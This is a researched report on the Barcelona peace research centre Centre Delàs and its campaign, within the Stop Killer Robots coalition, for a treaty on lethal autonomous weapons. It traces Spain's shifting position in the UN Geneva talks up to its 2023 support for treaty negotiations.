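# Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau and the campaign against autonomous weapons in Spain

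## The centre, the campaign and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau is a peace research centre in Barcelona. It studies military spending and the arms business, publishes its findings and campaigns on them. One of its causes is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It pursues this through Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups formed in 2012 to win such a treaty. Spain and other governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. It is hard to establish how much the campaigning in Spain affects what Spain says in Geneva, partly because of how the talks reach decisions.

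### A centre with roots in the arms trade campaign

The centre opened in 1999 and grew out of a Campaign Against the Arms Trade that began in 1988. It was at first the peace and disarmament commission of Justícia i Pau, a Catholic organisation in Barcelona. It was independent by March 2015, when Calvo Rufanges and Pozo Marín recounted this history in *Diccionario de la guerra, la paz y el desarme*. The centre is named after Josep Manuel Delàs, a reserve army major who had belonged to the Unión Militar Democrática, a clandestine group of officers opposed to the Franco regime. He later chaired Justícia i Pau in Girona and devoted the last part of his life to non-violence.

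The centre studies military budgets, military research, arms production and sales, and governments' failures to keep the agreements they have signed on these matters. Hegoa's *Listado de los registros* (2025), a Basque university library's catalogue, lists the centre's numbered reports. Those from 2014 to 2022 cover Spain's defence budget, its big weapons programmes, European arms exports to countries at war and the building of border walls. Report 23, from 2014, is about military drones. By 2025 the series had reached report 72, on arms dealings between Spain and Israel since October 2023. The centre's 2026 annual conference, which Bermejo (2026) announced in *De Palestina al mundo*, was on Palestine and global militarisation. Its date, 19 November, fell in the week when governments in Geneva were deciding what to do about autonomous weapons. Judging by these titles, autonomous weapons are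 a side subject for the centre, which it reached through drones and the arms industry.

The centre is small, but its exact size is unclear. The International Peace Bureau's undated membership page, *Centre d'Estudis per la Pau J.M. Delàs*, lists 40 individual members. No staff figure or annual budget is on record, but public bodies have funded some of its projects. Barcelona city council helped pay for the dictionary. The Catalan government's peace institute, ICIP, supported the *Global Campaign on Military Spending Handbook* by Brunet, Calvo and colleagues (2018), and the Valencian regional government financed the teaching materials in Centre Delàs' *Kit de educación para la paz*. None of these grants was for work on autonomous weapons. In spring 2025, Tica Font was president, Jordi Calvo coordinator and Pere Ortega honorary president, according to the author notes in Calvo, Meulewaeter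 and colleagues' *La economía de la guerra* (2025). Font, an expert in defence economics and one of the founders, is the centre's main voice on autonomous weapons.

The centre belongs to many networks for its size, including the European Network Against Arms Trade, War Resisters' International, the Spanish peace research association AIPAZ and the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), which lists it in *Our members*. Since 2017 it has also coordinated the Global Campaign on Military Spending, which involves more than 100 organisations in 35 countries. In that role it acts as a decentralised office of the International Peace Bureau, as the bureau explained in *GCOMS is now launching the Cut Milex campaign*. The centre was therefore used to running its part of an international campaign from Barcelona, and Stop Killer Robots asks its members to do similar work.

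### What makes a weapon autonomous

A crew on the ground watches the video from an armed drone such as the American Reaper and decides whether to fire. A missile defence system such as the Patriot can do more by itself. Its radar detects an object, its computer determines whether the object is a threat, and in automatic mode the system can launch an interceptor without an order. It does this in one place, against one kind of target. The kind of autonomous weapon campaigners fear would be given a description of a target and then search for it. The people who launched it might not know which target it would attack, or where or when.

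Font explained the difference between automatic and autonomous weapons in *Tica Font*, an interview with Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for non-profit groups. An automatic weapon follows fixed steps, she said, like a washing machine. With an autonomous weapon, the designers build the system and enter possible targets, and the computer then decides "what to do, how to do it, when to do it".

The washing machine comparison is a useful illustration, but it doesn't work well as a legal test. Taken literally, the definition at the head of this section also covers a Patriot in automatic mode, which selects and attacks targets without further intervention. In *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2022), a law lecturer who coordinates the campaign in Spain, classes both the Patriot and the Reaper as semi-autonomous because people still supervise key phases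 such as the choice of target. He cites a 2018 Red Cross count of about 130 autonomous systems worldwide and other counts closer to 300. He notes that these totals include semi-autonomous weapons; a stricter definition would reduce them sharply.

States have not agreed on a definition either. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and in July 2024 the UN Secretary-General's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024) collected the definitions and descriptions that governments had submitted. More than a year later Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* that there was still no agreed definition. The scope matters because a wide definition would cover missile defences that many armies already own and will not give up, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing that anybody has built.

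Campaigners avoid part of the difficulty by starting from the person instead of the machine. Their standard is meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand and decide each use of force to a sufficient degree. In his prologue to Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez's *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018), the robotics professor Noel Sharkey explained why weaker wording would be inadequate. Britain had promised that its weapons would always stay under human control, and a US directive of November 2012 required "appropriate" levels of human judgment, but neither government had fully explained what kind of supervision it meant. Sharkey pointed out that a "human in the loop" may be someone who programs the mission or presses the button that switches the system on. The phrase does not guarantee that anyone considers whether a particular target is lawful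 before the attack.

Font also talks of a human pressing the button, but she means the button that fires. Even that may be too little control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery identified a British fighter as a legitimate target and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Patriot also shot down an American aircraft and killed its pilot. Rodríguez Álvarez stresses that there were people in the loop both times, and he blames automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. This is probably the best argument for the word "meaningful". It also shows how much depends on the words "to a sufficient degree", since an operator with ten seconds and one screen has some control, and a treaty would have to define how much is enough. A teaching guide by TEDIC (2022), the coalition's member in Paraguay, has an exercise on levels of control over weapons and how each one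 affects human decision-making.

### How Stop Killer Robots formed and what it wants

Sharkey had been warning about robot wars since 2007, when he published an article on them in *The Guardian*. That year the British group Landmine Action also called for a treaty against machines that choose their own targets. In 2009 Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In its first public statement, ICRAC asked for a ban on armed autonomous systems and said that machines should not take the decision to kill.

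The coalition dates from 19 October 2012, when representatives of seven non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada, met in New York and agreed to campaign together. The next day, 40 representatives of such groups pledged to act at a meeting marking an anniversary in the fight against landmines. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published a report, *Losing Humanity*, in November, and the coalition launched publicly in London on 22 April 2013. Rodríguez Álvarez, who gives this chronology, notes that many of the organisations had already campaigned against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They therefore knew how to get a weapon banned and that doing so can take years.

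Their first demand was a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The coalition now asks, in its mission statement, for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" them. Under this two-tier approach, states would ban the autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and set limits on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which backs the same structure, says explicitly that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. Within the movement, Rodríguez Álvarez still wanted a complete prohibition in 2022, and he warned that rules on how armies may operate such weapons would amount to accepting that they exist. His concern was reasonable, but a total ban would also have to cover the missile defences, and few governments that fear another country's air force would sign it.

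The coalition grew from about 180 organisations in 66 countries in early 2022 to 301 in 76 countries at the end of 2025. In 2025 it widened its scope to include AI systems that propose targets or support military decisions, reasoning that harm starts as early as the collection of data that a targeting system will later use. A committee of nine organisations steers the coalition from Geneva. No Spanish group has a seat, but ICRAC does, and its members include Rodríguez Álvarez and his co-author Roser Martínez Quirante.

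The national members do most of the work, with little central funding. The coalition recently became a separate Swiss association, and its first accounts, for August to December 2025, show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs and 68,351 francs of support for national programmes. Split evenly, that support would give each member about 230 francs. Members do what they can raise funds or find volunteers for. In 2025 the Paraguayan group turned its office into an exhibition on AI for more than 200 visitors, the Colombian group ran a four-hour workshop for members of Congress and their staff, and campaigners in eight countries got 41 members of parliament to sign a pledge of support.

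Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* lists at least six Spanish groups, including the Centre Delàs, AIPAZ, the Madrid peace research centre CEIPAZ and Gernika Gogoratuz, a peace centre in the Basque town of Gernika. These groups, with academics from several universities, make up the Spanish campaign. Rodríguez Álvarez says its main activities are talks, university classes, printed and online materials (some of them on the Centre Delàs's website) and contact with political parties. Font gave Xarxanet a similar list, with more detail on the lobbying. The centre sometimes holds sessions with members of parliament's defence committee, and it tries to stay in touch with the Spanish ambassador who handles the subject, so that the diplomats know there is opposition in Spain.

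### Why one objection is enough in Geneva

That ambassador matters because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that strike civilians indiscriminately or cause combatants needless suffering. Its rules are set out in separate protocols, each on one type of weapon, and the member states can add new ones, as they did in 1995 for blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be legally binding on the states that joined it, unlike a political declaration.

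The first meeting on the subject, an informal one in May 2014, lasted four days. Two more weeks of informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. Delegates listened to panels of experts and questioned them. At the end of 2016 the member states moved the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to the same states. According to Sharkey, the states discuss the matter there in their own right. This group negotiates texts. By 2025 it was working on a "rolling text", a draft list of elements for an agreement, which the chair revises as talks go on.

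The members of the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others want, or insist on weaker wording before agreeing. The rule applies to a session's report and to the group's next mandate as well as to a protocol. Rodríguez Álvarez wrote in 2022 that the talks had been stalled for almost two years, although a large group of states was asking for a binding ban, and held the United States, Russia and China responsible. The members did not agree to start developing rules until November 2026, and they left open whether these would be binding.

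Civil society groups can speak in these meetings but have no say in the outcome. They need a government to propose and defend what they want, and government delegations take their instructions from their capitals. Campaigners therefore try to persuade the Spanish government, which for years did not support a treaty. Font argues that change starts with the public, because governments watch opinion polls and have little reason to oppose these weapons if their own people do not. She concedes that killing by algorithm is not yet among people's concerns. However, the Ipsos surveys that Rodríguez Álvarez cites found large majorities against autonomous weapons in several countries. Both can be true, because people may well tell a pollster they oppose the weapons and never think of the subject again, which would put little pressure on a minister.

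The consensus rule weakens the plan, because the United States or Russia could still veto an agreement even if Spain changed its mind. Spain was never the state holding up the talks, so its support matters less in the CCW than it would in a body that decides by vote. Once persuaded, a Spanish government can sign joint statements, help to isolate the objectors and, if the Geneva talks fail, take part in negotiations elsewhere.

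The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative forum because it can decide by majority vote. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, the third in three years. The Assembly had also ordered informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. But such resolutions are not binding, and the December resolution asked the CCW's members to finish their elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This returned the matter to the CCW, where a single state can block a decision.

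The Assembly can go further and vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states adopted in 2017. Font names this as the model. She says that many countries will only ever buy autonomous weapons, and that the campaign's work is to bring enough of them together in the UN's assemblies to put pressure on the rest. The drawback is that states can refuse to join such a treaty. The nuclear powers stayed out of the nuclear ban and kept their weapons, and most Western governments, including Spain's, also stayed out.

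## Up to 2021: a Spanish campaign forms while the government does not support a treaty

### From armed drones to autonomous weapons

The Centre Delàs's work on autonomous weapons grew out of its work on armed drones. In March 2014, when it still shared an imprint with Justícia i Pau, it published report 23, *Drones militares*, whose subtitle describes drone warfare as a video-game war with real victims. Calvo, Escoda and colleagues (2014) dealt mainly with targeted killings and with the United States, the chief user of armed drones. They considered these killings plainly illegal because nobody arrests or tries the victim first. They also thought armed drones trivialise war and make it easier to start, and that an operator more than 10,000 kilometres away cannot tell civilians from combatants on the spot.

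The argument from distance is the weakest of these. By the report's own account, a Predator drone can stay in the air for 24 hours, and its cameras give the crew a longer look at a target than most soldiers get. The argument also doesn't apply to autonomous weapons, where the objection is that nobody looks at the target at all. In their introduction, Calvo and colleagues already asked who is responsible for a bombing without direct human intervention, and what happens if a hacker breaks into the system or a programmer makes a mistake. They asked these questions about drones in general, but the questions suit autonomous weapons better than remotely controlled ones.

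The centre's analysis was stronger on the arms business, its usual subject. More than 70 countries already had drones, most of them unarmed and with a limited range, and the United States and Israel dominated the market. Spain's arms companies wanted a share, and the Spanish drone market was growing despite tight budgets. Calvo and colleagues expected the industry to invest billions of euros in armed drones. They warned that as this investment grew, the industry would press governments harder to buy and use them, and the trend would become more difficult to reverse.

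Peace researchers in Barcelona disagreed about what to do about drones. An article in the magazine of ICIP, the Catalan government's peace institute, proposed restricting their use for the time being rather than eliminating them as a type of weapon, so that campaigns could concentrate on urgent steps such as a moratorium. In *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población*, Tica Font (2014) also took the view that the underlying problem was how governments used drones, not the weapon itself. She signed the article as ICIP's director at the end of 2014, so it is not a document of the Centre Delàs, which she had helped to found.

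She treated autonomous weapons differently. In her account, defence ministries and arms companies had responded to the budget cuts after the Cold War by handing military tasks to private firms and setting out to build robots that would do the work of soldiers. Drones were the first step. A government that loses no soldiers avoids scandal at home, she argued, and the press loses interest in a war without casualties, so opinion polls don't turn against it. Autonomous weapons would extend this advantage and remove a political obstacle to going to war.

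Font ended with two conclusions. The first was that states must declare these weapons illegal if the programmers cannot guarantee that they will respect the laws of war. The second was that people must keep making decisions about life and death. Better software could in principle meet the first requirement but not the second. The difference matters for the argument with the Spanish government, which also judged the weapons by whether they could comply with the laws of war but did not conclude that a ban was necessary.

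### The campaign's first years in Spain

The campaign also had origins at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, where Roser Martínez Quirante and Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez taught. Their 2018 book, *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales*, is subtitled "a new challenge for the United Nations". It raises moral and legal questions, as well as a technical one that affects international security. If two armies deploy autonomous weapons, neither knows the other's algorithms, and nobody can predict how the weapons will interact.

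Martínez Quirante took this concern to Geneva. In November 2018 she spoke in Spanish for ICRAC, the academics' committee against robot weapons, at the annual meeting of the CCW's member states. She welcomed the general agreement that people should keep control over the selection and attack of targets (ICRAC 2018). She then went further than most governments, arguing that a program's results are not human decisions just because a person wrote the program. She said it is not enough for somebody to answer for the attack afterwards, because somebody has to recognise the target as a human being and consider whether the killing is justified. She also warned that the safeguards might be no more than switches that an army can easily disconnect. Early in the speech she asked for binding rules to restrict autonomous weapons, but at the end she made the larger demand of a treaty to prohibit them pre-emptively.

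Four months later the Spanish groups presented the campaign in Madrid. ICRAC's programme, *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots*, lists the event for 11 March 2019 at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, a cultural centre. The two authors were to introduce their book at six o'clock. At half past six, ICRAC, the Centre Delàs, CEIPAZ, the Catalan peace foundation FundiPau and DEMOSPAZ, a human rights and peace institute at the Autonomous University of Madrid, were to present the campaign. An open discussion on artificial intelligence was to close the evening. The programme names Rodríguez Álvarez as the contact person and lists no speaker from the government, a political party or the armed forces.

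The text printed with it repeats the coalition's original demand for a pre-emptive ban, which states could bring about through national laws as well as a treaty. It urges states to act before investment, technical momentum and new military doctrine make it difficult to change course, the same argument the centre had made about drones five years earlier. It names six countries that were moving towards more autonomy in combat: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. It does not mention Spain, although the international coalition had by then listed Spain among the states that did not support treaty negotiations. The speakers may have raised this themselves, but the text is oddly general for lobbying in Madrid, because a reader would not have learned from it that the Spanish government's position needed to change.

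In the same year the centre published its report 39, *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), on armed drones and autonomous drones. Rodríguez Álvarez, one of the academics who had brought the campaign to Madrid, wrote it with Font, Xavi Mojal and Pere Brunet. With this report the centre moved from the remotely controlled aircraft it had covered in 2014 to autonomous ones. *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* (Font Gregori, 2024) still referred to it five years later.

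The next presentation was at the University of the Basque Country's law faculty in Donostia (San Sebastián) on 14 May 2020. Gernika Gogoratuz's *Presentation of the “Critical Analysis of European Security and Defence” Campaign* (2020) announced it nine days earlier. Spain was under its first Covid lockdown, and the public could follow by video link. Jokin Alberdi, a professor at the university, was to present two one-hour sessions, with Font, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez taking part. The announcement gives "Critical Analysis of European Security and Defence" as the campaign's name, but it sounds more like a course title, and Alberdi may have devoted two of his classes to the subject. The supporting organisations included the Basque antimilitarist group Bake-ekintza and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

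Different groups backed the campaign in each city, but the speakers hardly changed. Font, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez were all based in Barcelona, and the two academics appeared at both events. This fits a campaign run by a few people in the time left over from other work. They had expertise and, through ICRAC, a standing invitation to speak in Geneva. Neither event seems to have been aimed at the officials who wrote Spain's instructions.

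### What Spain said in Geneva

In November 2013 Spain supported opening talks on autonomous weapons and wanted to explore the ethical and legal concerns. It then attended every CCW meeting on the subject from the first in 2014 through 2019. A Human Rights Watch survey of 97 countries' positions summarised this record in August 2020. Mary Wareham, who wrote the survey, also coordinated the international coalition, so she was not a neutral observer, but she quotes the Spanish delegation's own statements.

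Spain made its fullest statement of those years on 9 April 2018. Its delegate said that Spain had no lethal autonomous weapons and "does not intend to develop or acquire them in the future", and that any lethal weapon that was even partly autonomous "should be subject to meaningful human control". Spain had adopted the campaigners' standard but did not join the call for a treaty. The same week, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2018), delivered for all the member states, called the CCW the relevant international forum and welcomed the extension of the expert group's mandate. Eighty-four countries took part in that session. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, saw "significant convergence" there on the urgent need to negotiate new law.

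The coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, kept a running list of countries' views. On 22 November 2018 it named Spain as one of twelve states that did not support negotiating a treaty (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). *Country Views on Killer Robots* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019), dated 21 August, lists the same twelve. Half of them were members of the European Union at the time: Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The others were Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. Austria was the only EU member among the 29 states calling for a prohibition. Spain's position was therefore common in Europe, although most European governments had not stated it clearly enough to be listed.

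Two months later, in October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) issued a list of only eight states, without Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden. Spain is also missing from the March 2020 edition, *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020). The coalition most likely redrew its categories, perhaps to avoid alienating governments it hoped to persuade, so Spain's removal was probably not a success of the Spanish campaign, which had presented itself in Madrid that spring. The August list was of states that "do not support" negotiating a treaty, while the October list was of states that had expressed "firm opposition". Four governments are unlikely to have changed their minds together in nine weeks, and the 2020 Human Rights Watch survey still describes all four as not supporting a ban, treaty talks, or both.

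In written comments to the chair of the Geneva talks in June 2020, Spain repeated that respect for the laws of war "requires sufficient human control on all weapons systems". This covers more weapons than the 2018 statement, which was limited to lethal ones with some autonomy. But "sufficient" is no more precise than "meaningful", and Spain was describing what existing law requires without asking for a new law.

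The Group of Governmental Experts met three times in 2021. *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a list of speakers kept by Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, lists Spain as speaking on 3 August, in the debate on how to characterise the weapons, but not at the September session. In December Spain spoke once on the opening day and three times on the last. Russia, India and the United States spoke many times a day. Spain followed the talks closely enough to speak at the end, but it was not one of the delegations leading them.

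### The case against a treaty, and the reply

Spain gave its reasons only briefly, so the best case for its position combines the fuller arguments of other states that did not want a ban. The laws of war already apply to every weapon. They require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain, and a commander who has no control over a weapon can do neither. The Dutch government concluded in April 2018 that weapons outside meaningful human control are already illegal. Portugal suggested in 2019 that states should first examine how existing law applies. If existing law already prohibits these weapons, a treaty would add little for countries that obey the law, and the countries that worry campaigners most could refuse to join. A ban would also be hard to apply because, as the Dutch argued, most of the technology comes from civilian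 work. Spain may also have considered its allies, since the United States, France and the United Kingdom were on the shorter list of firm opponents.

On this view, it made sense for Spain to renounce autonomous weapons for itself, insist on human control and keep talking in a forum that included the big military powers. Spain could do all of this without considering such weapons acceptable.

The agreed phrase can be read in different ways. The Dutch government accepted meaningful human control as the standard, but considered it enough for people to exercise that control when programming the weapon, before deploying it. It did not require control over the selection and attack of each target. Martínez Quirante rejected this position in her speech in Geneva. A Dutch official and a Spanish campaigner could both have signed Spain's sentence of April 2018 and still disagreed about almost every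 weapon in dispute. Existing law does not settle which of them is right, and this is the best reason for a treaty. If Spain thought that the law required human control, it had little to lose by helping to define that control.

Spain's promise not to acquire autonomous weapons had the same weakness. Without an agreed definition of these weapons, a government can keep such a promise and still buy weapons with considerable autonomy. South Korea made a similar statement while investing in weapons with autonomous functions.

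Spain was already speaking of meaningful human control eleven months before the Madrid presentation, so the dates give little support to the idea that the campaign in Spain shaped the government's language. Denmark and South Korea had used the phrase in Geneva in 2015, and a Spanish diplomat could easily have picked it up there. Private contacts in Spain may have helped, but nothing on record from these years shows it.

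Campaigners in the Netherlands and Germany had made more progress. In May 2019 the Dutch parliament voted for binding international rules on new weapons technologies, including autonomous weapons. Two successive German coalition agreements promised to work towards a ban on weapons without human control. Human Rights Watch reports no comparable commitment in Spain. German diplomats still did not support treaty negotiations, and instead joined France in proposing a political declaration.

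## 2022 to 2024: the centre's arguments, its lobbying and Spain's position

In March 2023 Spain joined 21 other countries in calling for the urgent negotiation of a treaty on autonomous weapons, something it had not supported in 2020. The Centre Delàs went further, calling for a complete ban on developing and using the weapons. Tica Font made the centre's case at length in the journal *Papeles* in 2024, and more briefly in her undated interview with Xarxanet.

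### Font's case for a ban

Font, who signs the article as Font Gregori, begins by comparing the software of automatic and autonomous weapons. Automatic sentry guns, like those South Korea keeps on its border, follow written rules and usually tell a person from an animal by height, body shape and speed. If one fails, engineers can find the faulty parameter and correct it. An autonomous weapon, in her account, relies on a neural network that has learned from data and has hundreds of millions of parameters. This method always produces some errors, and nobody can identify which part of the network caused a particular one. People accept this in a translation program because they check the translation before they use it, but nobody checks an autonomous weapon's output before it attacks.

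Soldiers make mistakes too, so a supporter of the weapons can reply that the error rate is what matters. By that measure, a network would be better if it misidentified fewer people than frightened soldiers do. Testing could in principle show whether it does, but only for conditions like those of the tests, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones.

Her distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons is also less clear than it seems. Several governments make the same distinction because it lets them leave missile defences out of the definition of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's collection of views on the subject. Yet Farrés, Brunet and colleagues (2022) wrote in the centre's report 57, *La necessitat i la possibilitat de prohibir les armes explosives*, that air defence systems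 generally use artificial intelligence. Singapore pointed out to the UN that an autonomous weapon need not use it. A ban based on the errors of machine-learning software would therefore miss some weapons that choose their own targets and cover some that armies regard as ordinary defences.

Font's next argument is about the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. She asks how software could tell a Pashtun shepherd with a Kalashnikov from a member of the Taliban, or recognise that a soldier is wounded or ready to surrender. A camera can detect the rifle, but it is harder to detect the man's intentions, which soldiers judge from the situation and his face.

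Soldiers misjudge this too, but a better reply is that the shepherd example is a good argument only against autonomous weapons that target people. Many weapons would never encounter a shepherd. One that attacks only warships, far from any civilian traffic, does not have to judge anybody's intentions. Rodríguez Álvarez partly concedes the point, writing in 2022 that autonomous weapons cannot guarantee respect for the laws of war, except perhaps in a few narrowly defined circumstances.

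Some governments expect autonomous weapons to protect civilians. Sweden, for instance, told the UN that autonomy could bring more precision. Farrés and colleagues call the precision of new weapons a myth. They propose measuring "aggregate precision", which counts everything that can lead to innocent civilians being harmed, not only the system's technical accuracy. By this measure, a missile that lands exactly where it was aimed is still imprecise if it was aimed at the wrong house. This measure is more useful for the debate, though it applies equally to missiles aimed by people.

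Before an attack, a commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Font says this takes common sense and good faith, and she doubts that anyone can program these. She cites the legal scholar Markus Wagner for the view that the result depends on the values of whoever does the weighing, and concludes that people cannot agree on how many deaths are proportionate. But this argument applies to human commanders too. If there is no right answer, nobody can show that a program's answer is wrong or that a commander's is better. She can still argue that somebody should have to take responsibility for the judgement.

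A government could plausibly argue that the commander is responsible for the decision when a weapon flies for an hour over empty sea, because he weighs that decision before launch. The argument is much less plausible for a weapon that may circle over a town all afternoon, because the number of people near a target changes while it circles.

Font's last legal objection concerns responsibility. If an autonomous weapon attacks a market or a school, investigators could look to the programmer, the manufacturer, the officer in charge or the politician. The officer is the obvious candidate, but may not have known what the weapon would attack. Font says that in practice officers escape liability unless they were provably reckless, and that victims then lose their right to truth, justice and reparation. States could close this gap by making whoever activates the weapon responsible for whatever it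 does. But courts might hesitate to convict officers for something they could not foresee, and many officers would refuse to use a weapon on those terms. This would also be a new rule, so anyone who proposes it is in effect supporting a treaty of some kind.

Font presents the case for the weapons fairly. Soldiers behave worst when they are hot, angry, afraid or vengeful, and some rape and torture. A robot would do none of this unless somebody programmed it to. She answers that emotions also restrain people. The law may allow a soldier to shoot a child who carries a gun, but the soldier may think of his own child and try to capture this one instead. Both claims are true, and nobody knows whether soldiers spare more civilians out of pity than they kill out of fear and anger. Font weakens her argument by writing that people are fallible and these machines are not, which contradicts what she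 wrote about the software a few pages earlier. Her argument is stronger in the interview with Xarxanet, where she returns to her 2014 principle that people must make the decisions about life and death.

### Whether existing law is enough

Several military powers told the UN in 2024 that no new law was needed. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, summarises their answers in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Britain saw no gap in the laws of war, and Russia saw no convincing reason to adapt them. The United States thought the time was not right for a new instrument.

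Font also argues from existing law. She reasons that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters is indiscriminate, and so is already forbidden. Her article does not explain why a treaty would then be needed, but Farrés and colleagues do. A weapon counts as indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could ever use it with discrimination. Very few weapons meet that standard, partly because states do not want to give up weapons they may need. An autonomous weapon that could lawfully sink a warship would not meet it, even if it could not tell civilians from fighters in a village. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions sought separate treaties, and their experience is a better guide here than the general rule.

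Governments also disagree about what the law already requires. Brazil reads it as implicitly requiring meaningful human control, while Australia finds no express requirement of human control.

### Lecture halls, an ambassador and a town council

The centre takes its arguments to universities, and Font told Xarxanet that it mainly targets law and computer engineering faculties. She thinks a fascination with technology, strongest among the young, makes people slow to consider the issue. For example, on 3 May 2023 the University of Barcelona's law faculty hosted a one-hour presentation of Milton Meza Rivas's book *Las armas autónomas letales*. The Universitat de Barcelona's *Presentació del llibre* (2023) announced a panel of Meza Rivas, Pere Brunet and a professor of international law. Brunet is an emeritus professor at Barcelona's technical university and does research for the centre.

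Almost all the available information about the lobbying of the defence committee and the ambassador comes from Font's brief account. She gives no names or dates and does not claim that anyone changed their mind.

In 2022, Rodríguez Álvarez attributed the same work to a network. His list of participants begins with the Centre Delàs and includes the Spanish sections of WILPF and Amnesty International. He says the contacts with political parties were meant to get Spain to take a position in the international talks. His account is compatible with Font's, since she was asked about the centre and he was writing about the whole campaign. However, he signs as the campaign's coordinator in Spain and works at a university. The centre was one of several partners, though probably the busiest of the peace groups.

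Font's article concentrates on the laws of war, whereas Rodríguez Álvarez stresses that the weapons would be especially harmful to women, racialised people, disabled people and indigenous communities. His example is a facial recognition system that fails to identify a Black woman because its training data included no one like her.

At least one public body, the town council of Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, funded work by the centre that included autonomous weapons. The money again covered other subjects too. The project was on humanitarian disarmament, and its title names explosive, nuclear and lethal autonomous weapons. It produced Report 57, published in November 2022, which is mostly about explosive weapons in towns and cities but has a chapter on drones and military robots.

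In early 2024 the UN invited governments and civil society groups to submit their views on autonomous weapons. The UN's report includes 28 replies from civil society, some of them from groups in Paraguay, Finland and New Zealand, but none from the Centre Delàs. ICRAC, Amnesty International and WILPF, which all have members in Spain, replied as international organisations.

### Autonomous weapons in the Spanish parliament

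Spain's parliament has legislated on a weapon at the urging of campaigners before. In 2015 it extended the country's landmine law to prohibit the financing of cluster munitions, which a treaty already banned. Farrés and colleagues count Spain as the tenth state to take such a step.

The coalition asks politicians to sign a pledge on autonomous weapons. The Spanish version, Stop Killer Robots' *Compromiso parlamentario*, commits them to support their governments in negotiating a new international law that rejects the automation of killing and guarantees meaningful human control. It does not use the word "ban", so a politician who wants only strict regulation could sign it.

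The far-right party VOX took a similar position in the Spanish parliament, where it tabled a non-binding motion on military AI in November 2021 (Cortes Generales, 2021). VOX wrote that autonomous weapons should be allowed only under control strict enough for a person to take over at any moment, and that fully autonomous ones without human control must be prohibited. It wanted the next national security strategy to cover the regulation of military AI, and it worried about China, Russia and the cheap drones that had helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in 2020. It quoted army colonels and the UN's human rights chief. VOX is not an ally of antimilitarists, and its motion shows that endorsing human control commits a politician to little, since a party that wants a stronger army can do so as easily as a peace centre.

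On 3 October 2022, the joint committee on national security debated a different motion, from the governing Socialists, on AI and national security. The Socialist speaker talked about crime prevention, smart cities and a new supervisory agency, and the People's Party's speaker about emotion recognition and faked identities. VOX's speaker, Sánchez del Real, instead asked his colleagues to imagine an AI connected to a machine able to kill. He recommended Isaac Asimov's robot stories and proposed an amendment on AI that can do physical harm. According to the transcript published by the Cortes Generales (2022), none of the three mentioned Geneva or a treaty.

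For *The Expansion of the Debate on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Rodriguez and Martins searched the Congress website by keyword. They found plenty of activity on AI but cite no item on weapons. They worked for the InterAgency Institute, a research group that collaborates with the coalition. The institute planned a debate between Spanish and Portuguese members of parliament, with a screening of the campaign's film *Immoral Code*, and intended to take the results to Geneva. One aim was to clarify the two governments' positions.

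### How Spain came to support a treaty

Between 2022 and 2024, Spain based its position on the two-tier approach, which combines prohibition with regulation. Regulation could limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and require that operators be able to switch the weapon off. Sweden described the approach to the UN as a middle ground where consensus might be possible.

It attracts governments with very different aims because it does not specify which weapons to prohibit. Austria would prohibit any weapon whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control. South Korea agrees that states should prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law, but it opposes a treaty and does not think compliance always depends on how much a human is involved. The prohibition changes little if it covers only what is already illegal. But if Font is right about the shepherd,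 it covers nearly every autonomous weapon that targets people, and Spain's position is fairly close to that of the Centre Delàs.

According to Rodriguez and Martins, Spain and Portugal signed a 70-state joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. Britain also signed, so the statement cannot have committed its signatories to a treaty.

On 25 March 2023, the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries, including Spain, issued a communiqué on autonomous weapons at a summit in Santo Domingo. They undertook to promote "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with prohibitions and regulations, and called it paramount to maintain meaningful human control. They also promised closer cooperation with civil society organisations, a commitment the Spanish campaign can cite to the foreign ministry.

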